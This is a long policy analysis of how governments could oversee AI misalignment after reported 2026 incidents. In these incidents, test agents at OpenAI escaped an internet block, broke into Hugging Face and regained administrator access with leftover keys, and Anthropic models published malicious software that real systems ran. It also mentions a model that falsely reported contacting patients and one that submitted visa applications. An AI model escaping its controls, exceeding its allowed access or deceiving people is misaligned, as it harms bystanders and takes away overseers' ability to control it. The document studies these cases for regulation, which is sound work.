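Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test, and its field has no regulator comparable to those for banks or aviation. The same was true of a security company that one of Anthropic's models harmed. The model, which had no information that the company existed, put malicious software on a public site. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, including one at the security company, which was scanning new software for threats.

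General law fills this gap only in part. The federal law against hacking is aimed at people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic meant to break into anything. A victim can sue for negligence, but it must first know what happened. Hugging Face noticed the break-in but could not tell whose model was responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

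State laws on data breaches offer limited help because they generally require the organisation that holds the data to warn people, and here that organisation is the victim. If one of Anthropic's three victims had been a hospital, the health authorities could have investigated, but mainly to check whether the hospital had protected its records properly.

Bystanders may need special protection from AI because they may not know that they have been harmed, or by whom. When a lorry crashes into a house, the owner can see what happened and claim against the haulage company without involving a housing regulator. Victims of AI can do the same once they know who did the damage, and a large AI company can usually afford to pay. Three days after identifying the incidents, Anthropic informed two of the three organisations and tried to inform the third. Without that notice, the two would have had little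 reason to look for a break-in or to suspect Anthropic.

### Powers that reach the user but not the developer

Most sector regulators can order an organisation to stop using a model but cannot order the developer to repair it. In June 2026, a month before the escapes became public, the US government got around this limit by using export controls, which are meant to restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. It was worried that users could bypass the guardrails of Anthropic's Mythos model and of Fable, the version for the general public. The Commerce Department's order forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

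The department moved quickly and needed no new statute or agency. This is strong evidence that existing law can be applied to a frontier developer. A government that sees an urgent danger will probably find an existing power it can adapt.

But export law was written for a different purpose. A law on AI safety could set out what a developer has to prove, who judges the evidence and how the developer can appeal. Anthropic complained that the government's actions were overblown and had no basis in technical fact, and there was no agreed standard for settling the dispute. OpenAI came under similar pressure that month, when the White House wanted it to limit its strongest model to government-approved partners, an approach OpenAI called unsustainable. Also in June, the White House set up a voluntary programme for reviewing models before release, but Gold found in August that companies were still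 unsure which models it covered.

The export order also harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Unlike a supervisor's order to a single bank, it took the models away from hospitals, schools and software firms, whatever they used them for.

The larger weakness here is that export controls govern the supply of a technology. OpenAI was not supplying its prototype to anyone, so taking its products off the market would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The June order did not bring the test incidents to light either. Mythos 5 was one of the models in Anthropic's July disclosure, but Anthropic itself did not learn of the incidents until three weeks after the withdrawn models had returned. The order also responded to a fear of misuse, because guardrails mainly stop people from using a model for harmful purposes, and it shows what a government can do about a risk it has already identified.

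### Who had to be told, and who acted

OpenAI's first public account mentions Hugging Face, the maker of the faulty software, outside advisers and the company's own safety committee, but no regulator. The table shows what the main authorities could have expected to hear, what they could do and what they did.

| Authority | Did developers have to tell it? | Power over developers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
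| Federal Trade Commission | No duty specific to AI | Can demand documents and testimony, and act against unfair or deceptive practices | Inquiry reported in September, formal demands in October |
| Commerce Department | No, its testing agreements are voluntary | Export controls | Used them in June, over guardrails |
| State authorities | In California, for some serious incidents | Consumer protection; fines under California's AI law | Joint inquiry into OpenAI in June, over harm to users |
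| European Commission | For serious incidents, with a disputed exception for research | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | Talks in July, formal requests by October |

The Federal Trade Commission protects consumers and has no special responsibility for AI. News of its inquiry came on 30 September, amid scrutiny of incidents that companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). That was ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays that the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands on 14 October, each more than 50 pages long. The commission asked about security incidents and safeguards, requested marketing materials and documents on privacy policies, and planned to make executives testify.

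The request for marketing materials fits the commission's legal powers, because a company's advertising may be deceptive if it promises careful testing that the company does not carry out. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data, and the main victim was another technology company, but the commission can probably still find a consumer interest. It would then be judging the promises that OpenAI and Anthropic made to their customers, which is a different question from whether their models are under control. Still, its demands are compulsory, and no other American authority is known to have used compulsory powers over the escapes.

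In June, before any of the escapes were public, Fortune's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe* (2026) reported that states were investigating possible harm to users. A California law is more directly relevant. As Stix and colleagues note, it requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused neither. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applied.

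California also requires large developers to send its emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. This is one of the few American rules that apply to a model before its release. The rule depends on the developer recognising the risk, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June.

The European Commission comes closest to being an institution accountable for AI misalignment. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, whichever sector uses them. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. The Next Web quotes a lawyer who says that companies can be fined just for refusing a request for information, and that American companies are not exempt. When the EU lacked such powers, it spent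 months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

The AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August, so it could not threaten penalties when the incidents became public. Commission officials were already talking to both companies on 31 July (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, so it sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

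*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings may open in December or January. The law exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The dispute is hardest to resolve for OpenAI's prototype, which did most of the damage and was never on the market. So a single responsible office can close the gap only if the legislature also gives it authority over the stage at which the failure happens.

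On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic asking for explanations and said Congress should hold hearings (Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026)). In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News reported that by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the results. OpenAI itself imposed the most drastic restriction when it shut down the prototype and its close relatives in July. It later planned to pause training for several weeks.

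### Does misalignment surface early enough?

Leaving misalignment to sector regulators assumes that governments can manage it as it surfaces. This works only if failures appear early, while they are still small, if someone who can act sees them, and if people can undo the damage. The events of 2026 can be cited both for and against this assumption.

On the optimistic reading, there were warning signs, since OpenAI's agents first tried to get around the internet block two months before they broke into Hugging Face. The incidents also left plenty of evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, and Anthropic could read its models' reasoning in the transcripts. Once Anthropic started looking, it identified all three incidents in a day. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems before it knew who was responsible. One company's disclosure led another to search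 its records, so the industry learned from the failure without any regulator ordering it to.

There is also reason to think that hospitals and banks would see less of this behaviour than the testers did. The models were running without the protections that normally come with a product. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT and found that the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. At Anthropic, the newest of the three models stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. The pattern is encouraging, though Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases.

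The problem with this reading is that the warnings appeared inside the companies. In May and June, only OpenAI could see that its agents were getting out, and its own incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. The first sign to reach an outsider was the break-in itself, so a sector regulator waiting for the problem to surface would have seen nothing until 16 July, and then a break-in by an unknown model.

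Anthropic's incidents were even less visible. The earliest went unnoticed for about three months, until another company's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, told Osmonbekov she was taken aback that the developers took so long to detect the behaviour and failed to monitor the models in real time. The known incidents are only the ones that somebody found, so they make detection look easier than it is. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would also leave fewer transcripts like these.

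The damage was recoverable partly because the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test, but in the process they gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's research systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain that control. An agent trying to stay hidden or copy itself elsewhere could have done much more with the same access.

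Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of lost control by how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A strict loss of control is permanent, and they reserve the term for human extinction. The 2026 incidents look like deviations. Recovering from a deviation helps people prepare for the next one, but it provides little evidence about whether they could contain an agent that resisted them.

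Someone who favours sectoral handling can reply that safety has always improved by learning from small failures. Airlines study near misses to reduce crashes, and the mild failures of 2026 gave everyone a chance to learn before a serious one. That is a good argument for taking small failures seriously, but learning from them in time requires that people hear about them before the problem gets worse. OpenAI's staff first noticed agents on the internet without permission about eight weeks before the public heard about it, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened in the seventh week.

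## Coordination from the centre of government

A government that keeps its sector regulators can assign the problems that fall between them to a coordinating body. This body finds out what each agency knows and gets one of them to handle the problem. That would address many of the complaints about sectoral regulation without creating a new regulator. How well this works depends on what the coordinator can make agencies do, and on whether any participating agency has power over frontier developers.

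### The powers of the White House science office

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the standard American example of a coordinating body. Congress created it in 1976, after President Nixon abolished the White House's earlier science advisory system. According to the White House's *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, the office's director leads White House efforts on new technologies, including AI.

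OSTP's most basic power is to call meetings. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that the office's director or the president's science adviser (often the same person) usually chairs the National Science and Technology Council. The council's members include the vice president and the cabinet secretaries with large scientific programmes, but it rarely meets with cabinet members present. Lower-ranking officials do the work in committees and working groups. For the model that reports tasks it never did, such a group could bring the medical, banking and electricity regulators together with whoever can test the model.

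Working groups also divide the work when several agencies share a subject, and OSTP helps settle conflicts over which agency should lead. Blevins lists settling these conflicts among the roles missing from the office's formal statements of its duties. OSTP has no legal power to impose a settlement, so agencies accept one mainly because they expect the president to back it. If the president isn't interested, the dispute can go on for a long time.

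OSTP also has some influence over budgets. Each year it helps the president's budget office write a memorandum on research priorities, advises agencies while they prepare their budgets, and then helps the budget office review their proposals. The president, the budget director and the cabinet make the final decisions. Since this process is mostly about research, OSTP could more easily help fund a programme on detecting misalignment than help a hospital regulator get more inspectors.

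### What a coordinator usually lacks

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) cannot make binding rules for companies or fine anyone. In October 2022 it published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" with five principles for automated systems, which companies had no legal duty to follow. If a developer refused to let OSTP's experts examine a model, the office would have to find an agency with a suitable power and persuade it to act.

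OSTP also has trouble keeping people. The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025) counted 21 full-time employees there. Most of the people who work at OSTP are on loan from other agencies or universities, or hold fellowships that outside bodies often fund. In February 2020, according to Blevins, the office had 25 political and career staff of its own and 43 people on loan or fellowships. Borrowing lets OSTP bring in a specialist on a new subject without waiting for Congress to fund a post, but the specialist leaves after a year or two.

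A change of president can empty a team. OSTP's science division had nine staff under President Obama. CBS News' *Science division of White House office left empty as last staffers depart* reports that the last three left in 2017, a few months into the first Trump administration, though it also carried an assurance that all of the work was still being done. Some scientists want OSTP to have more career staff, who would remember what earlier administrations had learnt. Such memory matters for misalignment because a fault can take years to appear, and the official who heard the first report of odd behaviour may have left before the second arrives.

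Congress can question OSTP's director, whom the Senate confirms, but it has less power to do so when the director acts as a personal adviser to the president, because the executive branch has claimed that close advisers cannot be forced to testify. The only court to rule directly on that claim rejected it. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, urged OSTP to find ways to track agencies' progress on shared problems. Without such records, a coordinator can tell Congress which agencies attended meetings but will struggle to show that any of them made progress.

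### Why capable agencies may all wait

Agencies need a coordinator to make them act even on a danger they can all see, because each may expect another to deal with it. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) describes the problem with a broken traffic light on a busy road. One call to the authorities from any driver would be enough, but nobody calls if every driver believes that somebody else will.

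*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) models this situation as a game. Suppose n agencies hear that a widely used model may be faulty. An agency that investigates loses c, in staff time and in quarrels with the developer. If at least one agency investigates, every agency gains b, which is larger than c. If none does, they all receive nothing. Each agency decides alone, at the same time as the others.

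An agency does better by investigating only if it expects no other agency to investigate. If the agencies are all alike, the game has one equilibrium in which they all investigate with the same probability, set so that none would gain by changing its behaviour.

Let q be the chance that each agency does nothing. An agency that investigates always gets b − c. An agency that does nothing gets b unless all the other n − 1 agencies also do nothing, so on average it gets b × (1 − q^(n−1)). In equilibrium the two amounts are equal, which gives q^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that all n agencies do nothing is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

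The table shows the results when an investigation costs 30% of what it is worth to each agency.

| Number of agencies | Chance that a given agency acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | More than one acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% | 38% | 36% |

The chance that nobody acts rises from 9% with two agencies to about 26% with ten. Most of the increase comes from the first few agencies, after which the chance levels off just below 30%, the ratio of cost to benefit (c/b). *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) derives the same kind of limit for passers-by who see an injured person during an evacuation. Dividing responsibility also wastes effort. With ten agencies, at least two investigate more than a third of the time, when one would have been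 enough. Each agency's average payoff is b − c, the same as if it had always done the investigation itself.

Naming a lead agency solves this. If everyone knows that the banking supervisor will investigate, the other nine agencies have no reason to. The banking supervisor knows that they won't, and it is better off investigating and getting b − c than getting nothing. No agency gains by departing from the plan, so in the model no penalties are needed to enforce it. The chance that nobody acts falls from 26% to zero, and no investigations are duplicated.

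The model assumes that the agencies are identical, cannot talk to each other and care only about their own costs and benefits. Real agencies do talk, and Diekmann concluded that what a rational player should do has a definite answer only when communication is free. A regular meeting at OSTP would provide that communication. Real agencies also differ. *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which one member of each group could punish a rule-breaker at a lower cost than the others could. That member did most of the punishing. An agency that obviously has the right experts might likewise take the lead without anyone appointing it.

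The 26% is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people volunteer less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups usually do not fail more often. One explanation, from Bergstrom and colleagues, is that a few people who want to be the one who helps are enough to keep a large group from failing. They gave all but one member of a group ten dollars and asked who would give up a small sum so that the unlucky member got a share. Between 15% and 36% of their subjects wanted to be the one who helped, even when others were available.

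Some agencies compete for work, at least when it brings money and influence. In 2026 several parts of the American government wanted to test the most powerful models. There was less competition to check whether OpenAI and Anthropic had classified their own incidents correctly. A coordinator has to restrain the agencies that want to test models and find one to check the incident classifications.

Naming a lead regulator can also fail if the work costs the regulator more than it gains, which the model does not cover. A banking supervisor, for example, may see little benefit in spending its budget on a fault that mostly harms hospitals. Somebody would then have to pay it or order it to act. Naming a regulator as lead also does not give it the right to examine a developer's AI model.

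### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary programme under which developers can show the government their strongest models before release. It put three departments in charge of designing the programme, two of them acting through specialised agencies, and told them to consult several others.

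| Body | Part in the programme |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Jointly responsible; also sets up a clearinghouse for software weaknesses |
| National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon | Jointly responsible; its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security | Jointly responsible; consulted on which models count |
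| National Cyber Director | Consulted on the design and on which models count |
| President's science adviser | Consulted on the design and on which models count |
| Commerce Department, through its standards institute | Consulted on the design; not named among those consulted on which models count |

So the office that normally coordinates science policy had only an advisory part, as did the Commerce Department, which employed the government's AI testers. Commerce almost had no part. The lobbying firm BGR compared the order with a draft from May in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found that the White House had added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult. The White House had also cut the government's access before release from 90 days to 30, after some in the industry had pushed for 14. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary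 cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration had considered mandatory reviews. On 21 May Trump postponed signing the order because he feared that parts of it would get in the way of America's lead over China.

The order has the NSA's director decide which models count, an improvement on leaving ten agencies to wait for each other. But the director decides based on a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computers, so a model that deceives its users but is mediocre at hacking would fall outside the programme. OpenAI's prototype was good at hacking, but the period of government access runs up to the date when a developer plans to give the model to outside partners, and OpenAI never meant to release it. The order does let developers ask about models still under development, but nothing obliged OpenAI to do so.

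Another drawback of giving the decision to an intelligence agency is secrecy. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, predicts that the process will work as a classified intelligence function, with no public rulemaking. Developers may learn little about how the government judged their models and would have few ways to challenge the result. Secrecy could also keep the findings from a hospital regulator that needs them, which would defeat much of the purpose of coordination.

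There is also a shortage of staff. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute, the administration had cut CISA's workforce by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The center also said the order did not explain how CISA or the NSA would staff the new work.

### The dispute over who should test models

Before the order came out, Commerce officials and national security aides fought over which of them should evaluate AI models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) quotes a person who called it a "knife fight". The dispute continued after the order. In August, Gold found that some officials wanted to send testing through the NSA, while others argued that CAISI, the testing centre at Commerce, was the only agency with the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the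 work.

Both sides had a point. The NSA knows far more about attacks on computer networks than CAISI, a civilian centre with a budget under $15 million. But CAISI already had testing agreements with the leading companies and could, in principle, publish its findings. The ability to publish looked weaker in June, when Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results.

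Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the export order against Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people with access to the president. CAISI, which sits inside the department that issued the order, was only marginally involved. The government acted quickly but made little use of its own best-placed experts on whether the models were dangerous. A working coordinator would have settled how to make such a decision before the models arrived.

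### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant to coordinate the government's work on AI. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names Clayton as its leader, alongside Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, the president's former chief adviser on AI. The group is much more senior than those that usually meet under OSTP.

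Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Adopting the charter started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Clayton chairs the force. Michael, a vice chair, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of hacks, breaches and similar problems. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the voluntary accord that the heads of AI companies signed in September.

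This division of work is sensible, and a single place to send early warnings would have been useful in May, when OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet. The force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which is closer to misalignment than anything in the June order. The force's first case concerned a model Anthropic was testing, which had submitted visa applications.

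The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. But the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, and Trump calls the accord "morally binding". If a company fails to notify the force, the force cannot penalise it and must rely on a member that can. Ferguson's commission is the obvious candidate, since it had sent its formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic the day before the meeting. The Special Competitive Studies Project had warned in 2023 that a White House unit could not bind independent agencies. Including the head of such an agency in the leadership is a practical way round the problem, though the commission can still act only under the laws it enforces, which mainly concern consumer protection and competition.

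The June order made CISA one of the three bodies responsible for the review programme, but Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that by early November it had no visible place in the task force. CISA works with the companies that run power grids, water supplies and hospitals, and experts told Geller that the force could have trouble reaching them without it. The members named by the Associated Press and Ruberry also include no one from the agencies that regulate medical devices, aviation or road vehicles. The force would need some other way to learn of a flaw that caused only a few problems in each of those fields, which is the kind of flaw a coordinator is supposed to catch.

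The administration says the work should be divided among many agencies because AI affects so many industries. According to Gold, some in Washington add that a fixed system of regulation might soon be out of date. The June order likewise presents advanced AI as a security problem that needs coordinated action across departments. This argument has considerable merit. The Treasury knows how a failed bank would affect others, the NSA knows how attackers work, and CISA knows which pumps and substations run on old software. A new agency would need years to learn what they know, and would still have to ask for their help in an emergency.

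But this argument supports involving many agencies, not keeping overall responsibility divided, and by October the administration seems to have accepted that someone had to chair the effort. According to Ruberry, the force's report is supposed to determine the federal government's responsibility. Until it does, Clayton can bring the agencies together, but he has no clear duty to deal with a misaligned model and no power to stop one.

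### Biotechnology and the fish nobody regulated

OSTP had faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when companies wanted to sell the first genetically engineered products and no agency had been set up to regulate them. In June 1986 it published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided products among three agencies under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated food and medicines, the Agriculture Department regulated plants that might become pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency regulated pesticides and certain microbes. When two agencies had jurisdiction over the same product, the framework provided for one to lead.

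The federal biotechnology framework is probably the best precedent for the administration's approach. It needed no new agency or statute, companies usually knew which agency to ask, and it is still in use four decades later. Agencies have also been able to change who regulates a product when the original assignment was a poor fit. The FDA spent years reviewing a mosquito engineered to reduce the mosquito population, because it treated the added genes as an animal drug. In 2017 it transferred responsibility for such insects to the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates them as pesticides.

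The GloFish, a zebrafish with an added gene that makes it glow, showed the limits of the arrangement. When a Texas company prepared to sell it as an aquarium fish in 2003, two of the three agencies had little reason to regulate it because it was not a pesticide and did not threaten crops. The FDA could have treated the gene as an animal drug, as it later did with the mosquito, but it announced that it saw no reason to regulate the fish. It said that people do not eat aquarium fish and that there was no evidence the GloFish threatened the environment more than an ordinary zebrafish. The GloFish went on sale without a full federal review. Opponents sued, and in 2006 a federal court dismissed the case because the FDA had the discretion not to act.

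The FDA may well have been right about the glowing fish, and no serious harm from it is known in the United States. But each agency asked whether the product fitted its own law, and none was responsible for judging whether it was safe overall. That gap is tolerable for a fish, but it could also let through an AI model that had learnt to deceive its testers.

The framework also rested on a scientific judgment that applies poorly to misalignment. The judgment was that the risk of an engineered organism depends on what the organism is and how people use it, and that the technique of engineering is not dangerous in itself. That made it reasonable to regulate products and leave the technique alone. A misaligned model, however, picks up the wrong aim during training, so the fault arises in the technique. Institutions that wanted grants from the National Institutes of Health still had to follow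 its safety guidelines for genetic research. Frontier developers pay for their own training runs, so the American government cannot impose safety rules on them as a condition of grants.

### Britain's lead departments

The British government tries to decide in advance which department will handle an emergency. Under guidance that the Cabinet Office published in 2004, each major risk has a lead government department, which plans for the emergency, runs the national response and answers to Parliament. The environment department leads on floods, for example, and the health department on pandemics. If an emergency fits no department, the Cabinet Office picks one. This arrangement is close to the recommended solution to the volunteer's dilemma and requires few resources.

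In July 2024 the public inquiry into Covid-19 recommended abolishing the lead-department rule for emergencies that affect the whole country at once. The health department had been the lead for pandemics, and its plans concentrated on influenza and the health service. Other departments were responsible for closing schools and supporting people who could not work, and the health department had little power to make them prepare. The inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office to take charge of planning for such emergencies and to check on the departments. In its reply the government kept lead departments but gave the Cabinet Office a stronger role.

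A serious loss of control over an AI system could be an emergency of this kind, since containing it might mean cutting off telephone networks or electricity. Which department would lead is unclear. The technology department was the natural candidate until the new prime minister abolished it. Gold notes that the AI Security Institute has a reputation as a world leader in testing, but testing skill does not make it a lead department. In October the government split planning for dangerous AI agents among three bodies. Parliament can at least question Narayan, the minister who attends cabinet with responsibility for AI.

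The Cabinet Office could still choose a lead department after an emergency had begun. This works for floods, which give some warning and stay within a river valley. But the break-in at Hugging Face took a single weekend, so a department put in charge on the Monday would have missed most of it.

### Japan's headquarters under the cabinet

Japan coordinates AI policy through an AI Strategic Headquarters within the cabinet, created by the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025. The prime minister heads it and every other minister is a member. The headquarters draws up a national plan for AI, which the cabinet first approved in December 2025, and it can ask ministries and other public bodies to cooperate.

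Like OSTP, the headquarters exists by law, so a new leader cannot quietly let it lapse. It has an authority that OSTP lacks, because a ministry that ignores its plan is ignoring the prime minister. It would also be the obvious place to settle a dispute like the one between Commerce and the NSA. But the prime minister has little time for the details, so officials must do most of the preparation, as they do in Washington.

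The headquarters has much less power over companies. The Act's main purpose is to promote AI, and it contains no penalties for developers. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and can give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a general duty to cooperate. A Japanese hospital that found a model falsifying its records could expect the ministries to share information and the government to look into the case. If the developer were a foreign company that declined to change the model, the headquarters would have to rely on persuasion or on a ministry with powers under another law.

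## Proposals for a single lead institution

Japan's headquarters and the American task force can bring agencies together, but neither can order a developer to stop a model. A single accountable institution would have that power and the staff to use it. In 2026 members of Congress proposed several institutions of this kind, and a few states set up smaller ones. None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

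### The case for one owner

A single lead institution would have a duty that it could not leave to another agency. American courts can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, but the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they should generally not second-guess an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If a statute required one named official to examine every report of an AI system escaping its developer's control, an official who ignored a report would be breaking the law, whereas ten agencies that were merely allowed to examine such reports could all lawfully wait.

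A single institution would also bring scarce experts together and show them cases from every company. If it had received reports from both Anthropic and Meta, it could have noticed that they shared an outside tester and called the tester's other clients that afternoon. Defenders of the present system can point to hubs like Britain's AI Security Institute, which gathers experts without regulating anyone, but the institute has access only to what companies agree to share.

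A law aimed at frontier developers could also apply from the start of training, before any sector regulator has a case.

Finally, the legislature would know whom to question after a failure, and it could replace the official in charge or cut the budget. This is the most common argument for a single lead institution, but blaming the official is fair only if they had the means to prevent the failure. If Congress gave an official a long list of duties but no staff and no power to stop anything, the public would have someone to blame without any reduction in risk.

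### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, the same week OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Representative Houchin, a supporter, cited the break-in in a press release from Trahan's office and argued that such incidents should not be kept secret.

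The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would cover companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the largest companies would have the most duties.

| Developer | Size, measured over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report critical safety incidents |
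| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, have a yearly outside audit, register, and send regular summaries of the risks from models used internally |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

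The Under Secretary would have 180 days from the bill's enactment to issue three sets of rules. The first would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so that a short, vague document would not satisfy the law. The second would cover the licensing of verification organisations, including conflicts of interest, since developers would pay them. The third would specify which changes to a model require a new public report and which changes to a framework require a public explanation.

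All three rules would have to go through the normal federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft, invites comments and answers them. Agencies often need more than a year for one rule. The new office would have to find a head, hire people and finish all three in six months.

The Under Secretary could later raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This protects small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its authority. It also means that if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, the law will not cover some of those models, even if they behave badly.

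### Which incidents developers would report

A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", counted from when it had good reason to believe that one had happened. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), changes them or steals them.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
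3. The developer loses control of a model.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour do not count.

The third category is broader than its equivalent in California because it does not require death or injury. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and neither would any of the three compulsory rulemakings. Under a broad definition like the European one, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' unauthorised internet access by about the end of May, six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, it might never have had to report anything, because it was able to take the agents' systems offline.

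The exception for tests applies only to the fourth category, so a developer could not use it to avoid reporting a loss of control, such as an escape from the test.

The bill comes closest to naming misalignment when it covers deception of the developer, but this leaves out many cases. The model that falsely told a hospital it had contacted patients would probably not qualify, because it deceived the hospital's staff rather than its developer's monitoring. The new office would have to learn of that fault from the health regulator, and the bill sets up no regular process for the regulator to pass it on. Members of the public could also report critical safety incidents, but the Under Secretary would be required to review only developers' reports.

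Employees may be the only people who can report what happens inside a developer. An earlier draft of the bill protected AI workers from retaliation if they reported violations. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the July version for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* says instead that an employee could use the bill's confidential reporting channel but could lose their job for it.

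### The emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce use a four-step procedure to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
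3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

If the developer and the Secretary both use all their time, the hearing ends on day 40, leaving five days to issue the final order. That is a tight schedule for proving a danger nobody has seen before, but the time limits stop a temporary measure from becoming permanent through neglect, which is a risk with emergency powers.

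An order could cover models that a company is still training or uses only internally, so it could have reached OpenAI's prototype, which export controls could not. It would also apply to modified copies and, normally, to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Covering later models matters for misalignment because a new model can pick up a fault from the old one. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

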